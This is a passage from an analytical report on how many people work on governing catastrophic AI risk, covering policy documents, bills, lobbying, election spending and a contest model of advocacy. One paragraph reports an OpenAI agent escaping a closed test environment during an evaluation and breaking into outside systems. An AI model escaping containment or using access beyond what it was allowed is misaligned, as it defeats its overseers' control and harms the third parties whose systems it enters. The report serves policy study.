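- A complement makes dedicated work go further. A regulator that already employs auditors can enforce a new safety rule sooner, which raises k, the constant for scale and solvability.
- Neutral work has no noticeable effect. The SCAM Act, a bill in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), would stop online platforms from running fraudulent adverts, and it is hard to see how it would affect a catastrophe either way.
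- A rival takes up time or money that officials would otherwise have given to catastrophic risk, which lowers k.

A large adjacent field can be a reason to go into governance, although people usually cite it as a reason not to. The effect depends on whether adjacent people substitute for dedicated people or complement them. In a field with 300 dedicated people and 1,000 adjacent ones, each weighted at 0.1, treating the adjacent people as substitutes raises R from 300 to 400, so one more dedicated person is worth a quarter less. If they are complements who raise k by a quarter, one more dedicated person is worth a quarter more.

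### Ethics and consumer protection

The American Leadership in AI Act, a bill in the current Congress, shows how mixed this work can be. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists it under workforce development and research. The bill would give victims of non-consensual deepfakes up to $250,000 in damages, a provision that is neutral for catastrophic risk. It would also protect AI whistleblowers, with double back pay. And it would set up a Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the government's standards institute, to standardise red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

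The whistleblower clause does well on the test. An employee who sees a company hide a dangerous test result needs much the same protection as one who reports fraud. McAleese found only about six people in the field working on watchdog and whistleblower support. A general law could do more for whistleblowers than several of those six people, even if its sponsors were thinking mostly about deepfakes and jobs.

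Transparency rules help less when they require disclosures unrelated to catastrophic risk. The CLEAR Act, another bill in the tracker, would make developers list the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before a new model's commercial use or release. Officials couldn't use that list to determine whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Still, developers would get used to filing with the government before a release, and a later law could change what they have to file.

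Bias audits have a similar problem. They compare a system's decisions across groups of people on ordinary cases, so a model that behaved well during testing and badly later would pass. The part worth keeping is the auditor's right of access to the company. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would apply audits and transparency reports directly to frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

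Liability depends on someone being able to sue and the defendant being able to pay, and it suits frequent, fairly small harms. Damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than the harm would justify. The CLEAR Act caps penalties at $2.5 million a year per company, a small sum for a frontier developer. A legal order to stop is a stronger tool. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If such an attempt succeeded, it would affect catastrophic risk as directly as most of what dedicated advocates ask for.

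### Company safety frameworks

Several AI companies have published frameworks that say which dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will apply. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* compares these frameworks with laws and international declarations, scoring 21 instruments on 29 risks from 0 (the text ignores the risk) to 3 (it has provisions with enforcement).

| Instrument | Alignment and control | Security and conflict |
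|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| EU AI Act | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Google DeepMind's framework matched Anthropic's scores, and OpenAI's received 2.0 on security and conflict. By these scores, the companies' governance staff have written more about catastrophic failure than the EU's legislators did. But one person assigned the scores, which measure only what the texts contain, and a company can follow a detailed policy badly.

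None of the company frameworks scored 3 on any risk, because nobody outside the company can enforce them. They are also weaker where the company itself is the danger. On governance and institutional risks, which include capture of regulators and concentration of power in AI labs, Anthropic's framework scored 1.3 and DeepMind's 1.0. A company has commercial reasons to keep its models under control but few to limit its own power, so a framework is a poor substitute for outside work on seizures of power.

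It is harder to judge whether frameworks make binding rules more likely. Frameworks give legislators worked-out procedures to copy, as technical standards can, but they can also make a law look unnecessary. Lau and colleagues report that top AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on 29 September 2026, the same month that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The timing doesn't show that voluntary promises weakened support for the bills. But anyone who gives company governance staff a weight near 1 has to assume that such promises do little to weaken support for legislation.

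### Export controls and government testing

National-security officials have powers that safety advocates lack. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government review their advanced models. The administration also imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw a model from public use (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress didn't have to pass a new law first. For keeping a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it, this kind of government action is a close substitute for dedicated catastrophic-risk work, and perhaps better than most of it.

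This work does little about loss of control, which can start inside the company developing the AI. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment during an evaluation and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the models it used was an internal prototype. Limits on public access wouldn't have prevented the incident. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced the same month to test frontier models before deployment might not have either, since the agent escaped while OpenAI was testing it.

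The government bodies that do such testing are small. McAleese lists 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US center is the smallest of the three, even though most of the leading developers are American.

Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes an appropriations package that would allow up to $10 million for the US centre. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for roughly 40 people at most, with nothing left for computing power. The same package would give at least $55 million to NIST's existing AI measurement programmes. Some of that work could help people test dangerous models, so it would complement work on catastrophic risk even if hardly any of the scientists think about catastrophe.

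### Recounting the organisations by aim

McAleese's non-technical list has 45 organisations. Sorted by main aim, they look like this:

| Main aim or type | Organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk research, policy or advocacy | 33 | 269 |
| Government offices in London, Brussels and Washington | 3 | 85 |
| Broad institutes on AI and society | 4 | 60 |
| Grantmaking and forecasting | 2 | 35 |
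| Governance teams at AI companies | 2 | 20 |
| Security and technology policy (CSET) | 1 | 20 |
| **Total** | **45** | **489** |

The four broad institutes are the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The total is 429 without these institutes, 404 without the government offices, and 344 without either group.

Leaving people out entirely is too strict, though. The Leverhulme researcher who thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant expected a similar share at other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Correcting only the Leverhulme entry brings the total to 470, and weighting all four institutes at a quarter brings it to 444.

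The other weights are guesses. The company teams might count in full, CSET at half, and the government offices between half and full. The grantmaker and the forecasters don't mainly work on policy, so they don't count. The total is then between 357 and 399.

The top row also mixes different kinds of work. Its largest entry, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has 40 people and also studies AI's effect on jobs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills on AI and the labour market introduced in the year to 15 March 2026. A few entries could go in other rows. For example, two Chinese bodies with 15 people in total arguably belong with the government offices.

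With a middling set of weights, the technical side shrinks by 29%, from 604 to about 430. Governance shrinks by 18% to 27%. Discounting both sides therefore changes the comparison very little, and the usual mistake is to discount only one.

Unlike the governance figure, the technical figure also includes some help from outsiders. There must be thousands of officials, lawyers and lobbyists who work on AI policy and appear in neither table. If 5,000 of them contributed on average 1% as much as someone counted in the governance figure, they would add the equivalent of 50 people, and the two fields would be about equal. At 10%, they would add 500, and governance would be much more crowded. Nobody has measured this percentage, but the documents these people produce give some idea of it.

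### What AI policy documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 proposed and enacted federal AI documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. It uses a language model's ratings of each document on 24 risks. To be rated "good coverage", a document had to set out specific measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

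| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 (5.8%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16.4%) | 48 (7.0%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (5.6%) | 10 (1.5%) |
| Centralisation of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 (3.1%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (12.7%) | 37 (5.4%) |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (26.9%) | 48 (7.0%) |
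| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 (48.5%) | 73 (10.7%) |

The top four rows are the closest match to catastrophic risk. Because one document can appear in several rows, the table gives only a range for the share of documents that address these risks. Between 18% and 43% mention at least one of the four, and between 7% and 14% give at least one good coverage. These figures overstate the attention to catastrophic risk, since the rows also include ordinary cyberattacks and complaints about who profits from AI.

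Weapons and dangerous capabilities get slightly more coverage than discrimination, contrary to the common picture of AI policy as mostly about bias. This is probably largely because national security comes up in 415 of the documents, more than any other sector. Loss of control gets far less coverage, with ten documents in six years discussing it in detail, and only one discusses centralisation of power in detail.

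These numbers have several limitations. A narrow bill that died in committee counts the same as a major executive order. The archive mostly leaves out general laws that might also apply to AI, and the period ends before the busiest months of 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which produced the ratings, warns that the model tends to rate a risk as covered whenever a document uses governance language, which would make the true shares even lower. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* adds that the model misapplied one category, "governance failure", so the high score for that category is not meaningful.

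*Most AI governance doesn't govern* seems to find the opposite, because alignment and control is the best-covered of its eight groups of risks. But it covers a selection of 21 prominent instruments, including companies' own frameworks, while Hung and colleagues took every federal document in an archive. Loss of control gets hardly any attention in ordinary policy, and even in the prominent texts its average score is only 1.04, about the score for a passing reference.

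### Bills in Congress

Reading AI bills is a better guide to work on catastrophic risk than counting them. Members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). American Action Forum sorts such bills into five categories by intent. One category, "Mitigating Harms", includes bills on children's chatbots, copyright notices, quarterly reports of AI-related layoffs and a study of telecoms security, so using it to measure work on catastrophic risk would be badly misleading.

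The same is true of state legislatures. Consumer Federation of America (2025) examined the claim that states were considering more than 1,000 AI bills. A tracker limited to general regulation of private companies listed only 56 bills, of which 6 had passed.

The federal bills closest to catastrophic risk had made little progress by autumn 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, including one that would impose audit and incident-reporting duties on developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy planned a bill for an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators expected none of these to move, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

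### Redirecting adjacent work

The best argument for giving adjacent work a high weight is that nobody knows which expertise a crisis will require. Allan Dafoe, in his essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. Its outcome depended on espionage, the technical details of making a bomb, relations between the allies and the quirks of particular officials. No plan written years earlier could have covered all of these. Dafoe concludes that the field should have close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking.

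How much this work reduces the shortage depends on which catastrophe you expect. Dafoe thinks that if the danger is a superintelligent system that emerges soon from rapid self-improvement, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. In that case, an expert on competition law has little to offer. If AI is more likely to cause disaster by undermining nuclear deterrence or making repression easier, that expert and many arms-control specialists already work on closely related problems.

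Speed is another point in favour of adjacent work. Hung and colleagues found that some AI measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days. The June export controls did not require such a wait. If dangerous systems are near, an official who already has a usable power may be more useful than an advocate campaigning for a better one.

There is only thin evidence that adjacent work fills the agenda, which is one of two objections on the opposing side. The other is that it leaves the hardest risks with no one responsible for them. The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) does show lawmakers spending effort on other AI problems. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had his committee staff looking into data centres' effects on power bills, air and water, which is time they can't also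 spend on loss of control. But according to the article, a backlog of legislation of every kind is what has delayed a federal AI framework. At state level, the Consumer Federation of America put AI bills at about 0.4% of all those introduced, so other AI topics can't be taking up much of a legislature's time.

Some causes that compete with catastrophic risk for attention might unintentionally help reduce it. Pallone said a moratorium on data centres might be necessary if Congress failed to act. A moratorium meant to protect household electricity bills would also slow the growth of computing power for AI, which some people worried about catastrophe would welcome. The White House firmly opposes a moratorium.

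The complaint about ownership is much better supported. According to *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, attention goes to what institutions already have the tools to handle, such as safety tests and disclosure, rather than to the largest risks. Eleven of the 29 risks in the paper had almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments. They include monitoring for deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and coordination between governments in a crisis.

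The federal documents fit the same pattern. They cover weapons and hacking because security agencies already deal with those risks. No agency has a long-standing duty to stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control, or to stop the developer from becoming too powerful. Hiring more people to do what the adjacent fields already do won't change that. A few specialists in loss of control might change it by working inside one of those agencies, where they would have the legal power to enforce rules and colleagues who know how to write them.

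## How does industry lobbying compare with advocacy on catastrophic risk?

Businesses probably spend several times as much on AI lobbying in Washington as advocates of rules against catastrophic risk do, but the two sides were fairly evenly matched in the 2026 elections. We can't tell from either comparison whether one more advocate would do much good, because opposition makes extra advocacy more valuable only up to a point.

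### Lobbying in Washington

Paid lobbyists in the United States report their federal work every quarter. They give a dollar total for each client and describe the issues, but don't break down the money by issue. The reports leave out election spending, advertising and lobbying of state governments.

The totals in these reports measure different things. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), covers three AI companies. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives the figure for Meta, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates a total for all clients. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts people instead of money.

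| Who, and when | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, third quarter of 2026 | about $7.5 million | Federal lobbying on every issue |
| The same three companies, January 2024 to September 2026 | about $37 million | Federal lobbying on every issue |
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | $5.9 million | Federal lobbying on every issue |
| All clients, 2025 | almost $130 million | Payments to lobbyists for AI-related work |
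| All clients, 2025 | 3,570 people | Lobbyists who reported work on AI at least once |

Spending is rising quickly. The three companies spent nearly 60% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, and roughly half of their $37 million was spent in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic increased its spending from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Meta still spends far more than any of them. Its quarterly reports for 2026 total about $19 million, roughly as much as the other three combined.

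A later Bloomberg total isn't comparable with the earlier one, because the two analyses must define AI lobbying differently. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million in AI lobbying revenue for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government called a record at the end of that year.

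The figure of 3,570 people includes everyone whose lobbying reports mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres or a few related terms even once in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, but Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that they lobby on many other issues too, so the figure is not a count of full-time opponents. Dividing the $130 million among them gives about $36,000 each for a year of AI work, far less than a full-time lobbyist costs. The two figures may not cover exactly the same people, but the result is consistent with AI being a sideline for most of them.

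Not all AI lobbyists oppose safety rules. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 lobbyists working on AI, the device maker Medtronic had 30 and the American Hospital Association had 28. Probably few of them had a position on loss of control. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for 18% of all lobbyist-client pairings.

Even the leading AI developers lobby largely on matters other than catastrophic risk. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy among OpenAI's topics for the second quarter of 2026, and online child safety and energy among Meta's. Anthropic's lobbying reached a record in the first quarter, when the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

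Suppose the 3,570 lobbyists spend a tenth of their time on AI, and a tenth of that on safety rules for frontier models. That equals about 36 full-time people, some of them in favour of the rules. The shares are invented, but they show how little of the total may concern catastrophic risk. But if a safety bill looks likely to pass, a company with 50 lobbyists who already know the relevant committees can move most of them onto it within days. The lobbyists working on such bills today are therefore only part of the opposition advocates would face if they came close to winning.

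### Election money

Two networks account for most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections. Both work mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC network Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light AI regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

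Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The network includes super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July.

In April, an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that the company had barred the use of its first gift to influence federal elections, though many people had expected it to pay for election adverts. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* suggested that candidates who favour AI safety might be outspent by even more than expected. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that neither could be used to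 influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network.

The restriction matters, but if Public First Action would otherwise have paid for public education out of unrestricted gifts, Anthropic's money may have freed those gifts for campaigns. Anthropic's gifts also distort some totals for industry influence. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and leading individuals to political groups at more than $180 million, but that total includes Anthropic's donations, so not all of it was given to oppose regulation.

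Between them, the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts more groups and puts the spending in his favour at $19 million.

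Bores lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39% in the early count reported in Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The side with about twice the money lost, but money was hardly the only factor. Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. The result was not much of a victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised much the same regulation as Bores.

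After that, the spending slowed. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. AI super PACs of every kind spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle.

### What advocates can spend

Public First Action has enough money to rival some of the companies' lobbying budgets. In July it started a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is twice what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter. Anthropic's $40 million for education and policy is about twice what the three companies spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. A dollar spent on public persuasion may influence a bill less than a dollar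 spent on a lobbyist who can get a meeting with the committee's chair.

Most organisations in the field are much smaller than Public First. In September 2025, before Public First existed, McAleese counted about 79 full-time advocates worldwide. If each cost $200,000 a year, they would have cost about $16 million, an eighth of what lobbyists received for AI-related work in Washington that year. Public First has therefore changed the balance a good deal, and it relies heavily on one AI company to fund its policy work.

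Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First has money behind it on the other side, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. His complaint is more accurate for lobbying than for elections.

### The value of one more advocate

A contest model can take account of opposition without subtracting lobbyists from advocates. Let A be the resources of a law's advocates and B those of its opponents, and suppose that the chance of passing the law equals the advocates' share of the total:

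p = A / (A + B)

The race between alignment and capabilities research had the same form, but the formula suits lobbying better because both sides are trying to persuade the same officials. Differentiating with respect to A gives the gain from one more unit of advocacy:

dp/dA = B / (A + B)²

If advocates have 20 units, the gain depends on the opposition like this:

| Opposition (B) | Chance of passing the law | Gain from one more unit of advocacy |
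|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.0080 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.0125 |
| 60 | 25% | 0.0094 |
| 180 | 10% | 0.0045 |
| 380 | 5% | 0.0024 |

With no opposition, the law passes anyway and extra advocacy adds nothing. As opposition grows, each extra unit of advocacy becomes more valuable until opposition equals advocacy, and then becomes less valuable. When 20 units of advocacy face 180 units of opposition, one more unit of advocacy raises the chance of success by 0.45 percentage points, compared with 1.25 points in an even contest. Advocates who are outspent nine to one are therefore less likely to succeed than advocates in an even contest, and their next dollar also adds only about a third as much to their chance of success.

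The model also implies that when opponents dominate, the value of adding an advocate depends little on how few there already are. Under logarithmic returns, cutting a field to a tenth of its size makes one more person ten times as valuable. But in the model, if advocates face 180 units of opposition and their own resources fall from 20 units to 2, the gain from one more unit rises only from 0.0045 to 0.0054, or by about a fifth. A small headcount is therefore much weaker evidence for going into contested advocacy than for going into alignment or policy research, where few people are working to undo the results.

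How evenly matched American advocates and industry are depends on which money we count. The last column of the table below shows how much advocates gain from one more unit of resources, as a share of the most that advocates with the same resources could gain from it.

| Comparison | Opposition (B) | Advocacy (A) | B/A | Share of maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI super PAC spending to late June 2026 | $22 million | $28 million | 0.8 | 99% |
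| Money the two networks had raised by mid-2026 | $140 million | $100 million | 1.4 | 97% |
| Lobbyist–client pairs in 2025, corporate and non-corporate | 5,016 | 1,094 | 4.6 | 59% |
| AI lobbying payments in 2025 and McAleese's advocates at $200,000 each | $130 million | $16 million | 8 | 39% |

The first row uses Transformer's totals, as Rogelberg reports them, and contradicts the common impression that industry far outspent the other side in the primaries. The $100 million in the second row adds Anthropic's July gift to what Public First Action had raised by June, so about $40 million of it could not be spent on elections. The bottom two rows count every business lobbyist as an opponent of safety rules, which overstates B. The third row also overstates A, because it counts every union and university as a safety advocate. On a bill that only frontier developers cared about, the two sides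 might be much more evenly matched.

### Opponents who respond

The model treats B as fixed, but opponents may spend more because advocates do. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for AI legislation. Public First then started as a counterweight to Leading the Future. If each extra unit of advocacy brings in m units of opposition, the gain becomes:

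(B − mA) / (A + B)²

If opponents match every dollar (m = 1) in an even contest, both sides spend more but the odds stay at 50%, so the gain is zero. Advocates with 20 units against 180 still gain 0.0040 per unit under the same matching, almost as much as before. Extra money is therefore more useful to the badly outspent side than to evenly matched rivals, which reverses the earlier result. The outspent side gains nothing only if opponents add nine dollars for each of its own.

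Opponents have not kept matching advocates' spending so far. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Brockman told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, and called the matter a distraction. The network also chose to leave money unspent during a close general election. Its donors might not hold back if a strict federal safety bill were close to passing, since the bill would threaten them more directly than any one candidate.

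### When political money backfires

Some of the money spent against the advocates may have helped them. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Bores became nationally known because he was Leading the Future's main target. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of his primary, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the other side's spending.

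If a tenth of the opponents' 180 units ends up helping the advocates, effective advocacy rises from 20 to 38 and effective opposition falls to 162. The law's chance of passing nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%, but the gain from one more unit of advocacy falls slightly, from 0.0045 to about 0.0041. The opponents' misdirected spending therefore makes the law more likely to pass without strengthening the case for giving more to its advocates.

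Advocates' money can backfire too. On the night he won, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't take direction from either of them. Voters who distrust AI companies may not care that one of them is paying for safety advocacy, and an opponent can easily present such a campaign as one company's attempt to hold back a rival.

The November results could be read as strong evidence that industry spending backfired. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where AI groups spent $4 million to $5 million backing the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto or AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

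But 2026 was a good year for Democrats, who took Senate seats in Iowa, Texas and Kansas, and most of the losing candidates were Republicans. Public First also backed losing Republicans. Its network spent $960,000 supporting a candidate in an Alabama primary who then lost the general election, and $600,000 opposing a Republican in Colorado who also lost. A swing towards Democrats explains most of these results without any backlash against AI money. White's count also includes races where only the crypto industry spent heavily.

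Primary win rates are just as hard to interpret. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed won their primaries and only one lost. Public First Action backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost. These records are strong largely because both networks mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. White calls this a strategy of backing the winners. It buys or rewards loyalty for relatively little money and makes the groups look more powerful than they are.

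This kind of influence doesn't depend on changing who wins. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White argued that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other politicians. Leading the Future's $8 million was well spent if 20 legislators drop their safety bills because they saw what happened to Bores, but not if they noticed instead that Lasher won on much the same platform. The contest model could describe either outcome, but A and B would have to measure pressure on legislators over a particular bill, which is only loosely related to election spending.

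### Public opinion

Most Americans broadly side with the advocates. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. On midterm election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life.

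These objections have little to do with catastrophe, and AI does not yet decide many votes. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance to voters faster than any other issue the firm tracked, but it still ranked only 29th of 39. A senator can therefore agree with the 57% of voters who think AI is risky and still safely do nothing about a bill on testing frontier models.

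Public support could lower or raise the value of extra advocacy. It might lower it by adding a fixed amount to the advocates' side. If advocates have 20 units against their opponents' 180, and public opinion adds another 160 to the advocates' side, the law has a 50% chance of passing, but one more unit of advocacy adds only 0.14 percentage points. Alternatively, public support might raise the value by making each unit of advocacy more persuasive. If it makes the 20 units nine times as effective, the chance is again 50%, but one more unit adds 1.25 percentage points.

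For catastrophic risk, the second version seems more accurate. Voters who dislike AI have no reason to ask for incident reports or outside testing unless someone explains to them, or to their representatives, what these measures are for. Most of the British parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed had never had that conversation before. The first version fits data centres better, since people who live near a proposed site will organise without much help.

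### Companies that support some safety rules

A single B for the industry makes little sense because companies want different laws. Anthropic gave tentative support to an amended version of California's SB 1047 and later endorsed other state legislation. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future says it supports regulation too, as long as Congress leads.

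The same donor can therefore support one proposal and oppose another, depending on the details. Leading the Future's money would count towards B for another state law like the RAISE Act. It might count towards A for a federal standard that included modest testing rules and cancelled all state laws, which some safety advocates would oppose. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so it might fight limits on chip sales but have no strong view on incident reporting. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $37 million since 2024, but that total can't measure opposition to any particular rule.

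Advocates also sometimes try to stop a law. In 2025, allies of President Trump attached a provision to a tax and spending bill that would have prevented states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Bloomberg Government reports that Congress removed it at the last minute, even though the administration and major AI companies favoured a single federal standard. Blocking a measure in Congress is usually easier than passing one, so a small group can have more influence when it opposes a bill than its budget would suggest. The removal didn't settle the dispute, as Trump later signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws.

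These divisions let advocates recruit companies instead of trying to match the industry's spending. If advocates have 20 units against their opponents' 180, raising another 30 lifts the law's chance of passing from 10% to about 22%. Persuading companies with 30 units to change sides lifts it to 25%, because it also reduces the opponents' total. But companies usually want something in return, as when the sponsors of SB 53 gave up outside audits to save the bill. If the concessions halve the harm the law would prevent, a 25% chance of passing it is worth the same as a 12.5% chance of passing the full version, which is only slightly better than the original 10% and much worse than 22%.

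## Which parts of catastrophic-risk governance have the fewest people?

Within catastrophic-risk governance, the fewest people work on seizures of power, international institutions and treaty verification. Estimates for these areas range from a handful of people to a few dozen, out of McAleese's total of about 500. Policy research is much better staffed, so the average for the field is a poor guide to any one part of it. Some of the gaps are good openings for a newcomer because nobody got round to the work, but others exist because the work is very hard or needs access that few people have.

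### Researchers and advocates

In spring 2025, Jason Green-Lowe counted the American AI governance workforce in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his series of posts arguing for more spending on political advocacy. Green-Lowe, who then ran a Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), found 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

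He worked from organisations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn. He counted anyone with a title such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and government relations, communications and engagement staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors, people at organisations that mainly raise funds or recruit for the field, everyone in technical alignment, and anyone who seemed to want AI left entirely to private companies.

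Green-Lowe didn't publish the list, because many of the organisations on it prefer a low profile, so readers can't easily check it. His more debatable choices change the ratio only moderately. He excluded CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon, and counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also excluded 64 researchers at three British organisations whose work might be useful in Washington, and counting them would raise it to 4.8. McAleese's worldwide list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has a similar imbalance, with 79 of its 489 people under advocacy.

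Green-Lowe sees advocacy as the central activity and research as support for it. He thinks research changes the law mostly by making advocates more effective, so one more researcher is worth more when there are more advocates to help. When there are very few, adding another advocate does more than adding a researcher. He also thinks most governance research is too many steps away from any decision. For example, a paper on the general risks of open models has no effect on the law until someone turns it into a proposal, someone else drafts a bill, and an advocate persuades a legislator to take it up.

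A simple formula makes the argument more precise:

V = Aᵃ × Rᵇ

Here V is the good the field does, A is the number of advocates and R is the number of researchers. The exponents a and b measure how much V rises when A or R grows by 1%. Differentiating with respect to each and dividing gives:

(value of one more advocate) / (value of one more researcher) = (a/b) × (R/A)

R/A, the number of researchers per advocate, is 3.6. If 1% more advocates and 1% more researchers would do equal good, one more advocate is worth 3.6 times as much as one more researcher. The present mix is right only if 1% more researchers would do 3.6 times as much good as 1% more advocates. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe supposes that a good advocate might be worth ten good researchers. For that to be true, 1% more advocates would have to do nearly three times as much good as 1% more researchers.

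The formula leaves out opponents. When industry dominates a fight over a bill, having few advocates does little to make each one more valuable, so 3.6 is probably too high for work on a contested bill. It is more plausible for explaining a risk to officials who have never heard of it.

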